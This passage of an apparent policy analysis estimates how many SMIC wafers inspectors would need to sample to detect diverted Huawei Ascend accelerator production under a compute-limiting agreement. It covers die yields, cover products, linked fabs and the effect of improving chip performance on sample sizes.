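Sources disagree less about the dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 that replaces it has two of about 400 mm². The formula for round wafers gives 76 of the larger dies per wafer and 137 of the smaller. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley counts 78 of the larger dies per wafer, so the formula seems sound.

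Yield is much less certain. In early 2025, CSIS put SMIC's yield at about 20%, while *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* cited a Financial Times report of nearly 40%. Zafar, citing a snippet of a Morgan Stanley report posted on social media, says the bank expected 30% for 2025 and 70% by 2027. Tom's Hardware gives a yield of about 20% for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer that uses SMIC.

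Some of these sources may be counting different things. Wccftech describes the 20% as the share of fully functional chips. Tom's Hardware notes that a manufacturer might sell some of Cambricon's rejects as lesser products, and a violator could use those rejects too.

Epoch AI shows that yield falls sharply as dies get larger. If 70% of SMIC's 137 mm² phone processors work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies flawless. For the two Ascend dies, the flawless share would be 18% at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm². A usable-die yield of 40% for the Ascend 950 therefore assumes that a few dies with defects can still be used.

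With these inputs, the calculation is:

1. A wafer holds 137 dies, of which about 55 are usable.
2. Each accelerator needs two dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80% survive packaging, close to the 75% that industry sources gave CSIS for the 910C, which leaves about 22 accelerators per wafer.
3. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so a diverted wafer carries about 11 H100-equivalents, compared with 43 in the base case.
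4. To match 10,000 base-case accelerators, or 25,000 H100-equivalents, the operator needs 50,000 Ascends and has to divert about 2,280 wafers.
5. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of those among 480,000 wafers a year, inspectors have to examine about 630.

Inspectors need to check 6,128 wafers in the base case. The sample for the Chinese fab is smaller because that fab starts 2.5 times fewer wafers and each wafer carries 3.9 times less computing power.

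Inspectors would lose much of this advantage if an agreement counted accelerators without regard to their computing power. The Chinese wafer yields more accelerators than the base-case wafer because its dies are half the size. To catch a diversion of 10,000 accelerators from the Chinese fab, inspectors would have to examine about 3,100 wafers a year, even though those accelerators would have only a fifth of the computing power of 10,000 base-case accelerators.

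The next table gives the yearly sample for 25,000 H100-equivalents across most of the published range.

| Usable-die yield | Diverted wafers | Sample at 20,000 starts a month | Sample at 40,000 | Sample at 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,600 | 160 | 310 | 470 |
| 40% | 2,300 | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 60% | 1,500 | 470 | 940 | 1,400 |

At a yield of 20%, the operator has to divert three times as many wafers as at 60%, so inspectors can examine a third as many for the same chance of detection. This gives the operator a reason to understate its yield. If it persuaded inspectors that the yield was 20% when it was really 60%, they would examine about 310 wafers at the middle fab size and have only a 63% chance of detecting the diversion.

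Ascends may also deliver less computing power in practice than their specifications suggest. According to CSIS, DeepSeek found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, compared with about 77% based on the specifications. The shortfall may be larger for training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. A violator with the same problems would need more than 50,000 Ascends and so would have to divert more wafers.

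However, Huawei's switch to smaller dies, probably made to save money, makes the inspectors' job harder. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, a wafer yields about 13 flawless 910C dies or about 48 flawless 950 dies. Each 950 is weaker, but a wafer of them still carries more than twice as much computing power, so a violator would need to divert fewer than half as many wafers for the same total.

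### Cover products and neighbouring fabs

Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on the same process as the Ascend 950, is an obvious cover product. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took one apart and measured its die at about 140 mm². A wafer holds about 430 of these dies, so a photograph would still distinguish it from a wafer with 137 Ascend dies, though the difference is smaller than in the base case.

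There would be plenty of phone wafers to hide AI wafers among. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take roughly 49,000 wafers at the yields above, or a tenth of the fab's yearly total. In the base case, an outside customer might complain about missing phone processors, but here Huawei would be the customer for both products and would have no reason to complain if it was part of the scheme.

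Memory accounts would also be less useful than in the base case. About half of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 are a version of the 950 that probably uses slower memory, similar to that in phones, instead of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed that version for the part of running a model that depends least on memory speed. This makes it a poorer choice for a secret training project, but inspectors could not rule out its use in one.

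At SMIC, inspectors would need to include two connected buildings on the sampling list. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One building makes advanced chips and is under US sanctions, while the other officially runs only older processes.

Other companies are also learning to make these chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two latest 7 nm-class processes to its rival Hua Hong at the government's direction. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Inspectors could respond by examining the same share of wafers, 0.13%, at every fab that can run these processes.

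Inspectors' advantage in China may not last. If China reached its reported target of 100,000 wafers a month, the sample needed to detect 25,000 H100-equivalents would rise to about 1,600 wafers. At the 70% yield that Morgan Stanley expected by 2027, it would be about 2,750, nearly half the base-case figure.

### When accelerators get better

If an agreement limits computing power, a violator with better accelerators needs fewer of them. The next table shows estimates for the base-case fab as accelerators improve and the goal stays at 25,000 H100-equivalents a year, assuming that each accelerator still uses the same amount of silicon.

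| Performance of each accelerator | Accelerators needed | Diverted wafers | Sample for 95% | Chance of detection if inspectors still examine 6,128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10,000 | 585 | 6,100 | 95% |
| 2 times | 5,000 | 293 | 12,200 | 78% |
| 4 times | 2,500 | 147 | 24,200 | 53% |
| 8 times | 1,250 | 74 | 47,600 | 32% |

Each time chip performance doubles, inspectors must check twice as many wafers to keep the same chance of detecting hidden chips. If an agreement fixed the fraction of wafers sampled, inspectors would lose most of that chance after three doublings.

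How soon that happens depends on where the improvement comes from. Huawei plans to double the Ascend's performance in each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in 2028. Epoch AI notes that little of this can come from denser circuits, because the next chip uses the same process as the 950 and the one after that should gain only about 20% in density. Most of the rest would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A chip that is twice as fast because it contains twice as much silicon takes up twice as much of a wafer, so the violator saves no wafers and the sample size stays the same. Larger dies would help inspectors, because a larger share of the dies would fail.

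Stacking dies on top of one another has a similar limitation. Huawei plans to stack dies in its Ascend chips from 2030 to fit more transistors into the same footprint. But the fab still has to make every layer, so a chip with two layers of logic needs about twice the wafer area of a chip with one.

As TSMC offers denser processes, Nvidia can get more computing power from each square millimetre of silicon. Epoch AI puts the B300's peak at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and assumes, with wide uncertainty, that Rubin Ultra will reach about 38 quadrillion in 2028. If 8-bit performance rose by the same factor of 2.8 and Rubin Ultra used no more silicon than the B300, the base-case sample would grow to about 17,000 wafers a year.

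Inspectors would therefore do better to track computing power per wafer than performance per chip, and to recalculate the sample size whenever a new generation of chips enters production. They might have to do this every year. Huawei plans annual upgrades through 2029 and has brought forward its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).
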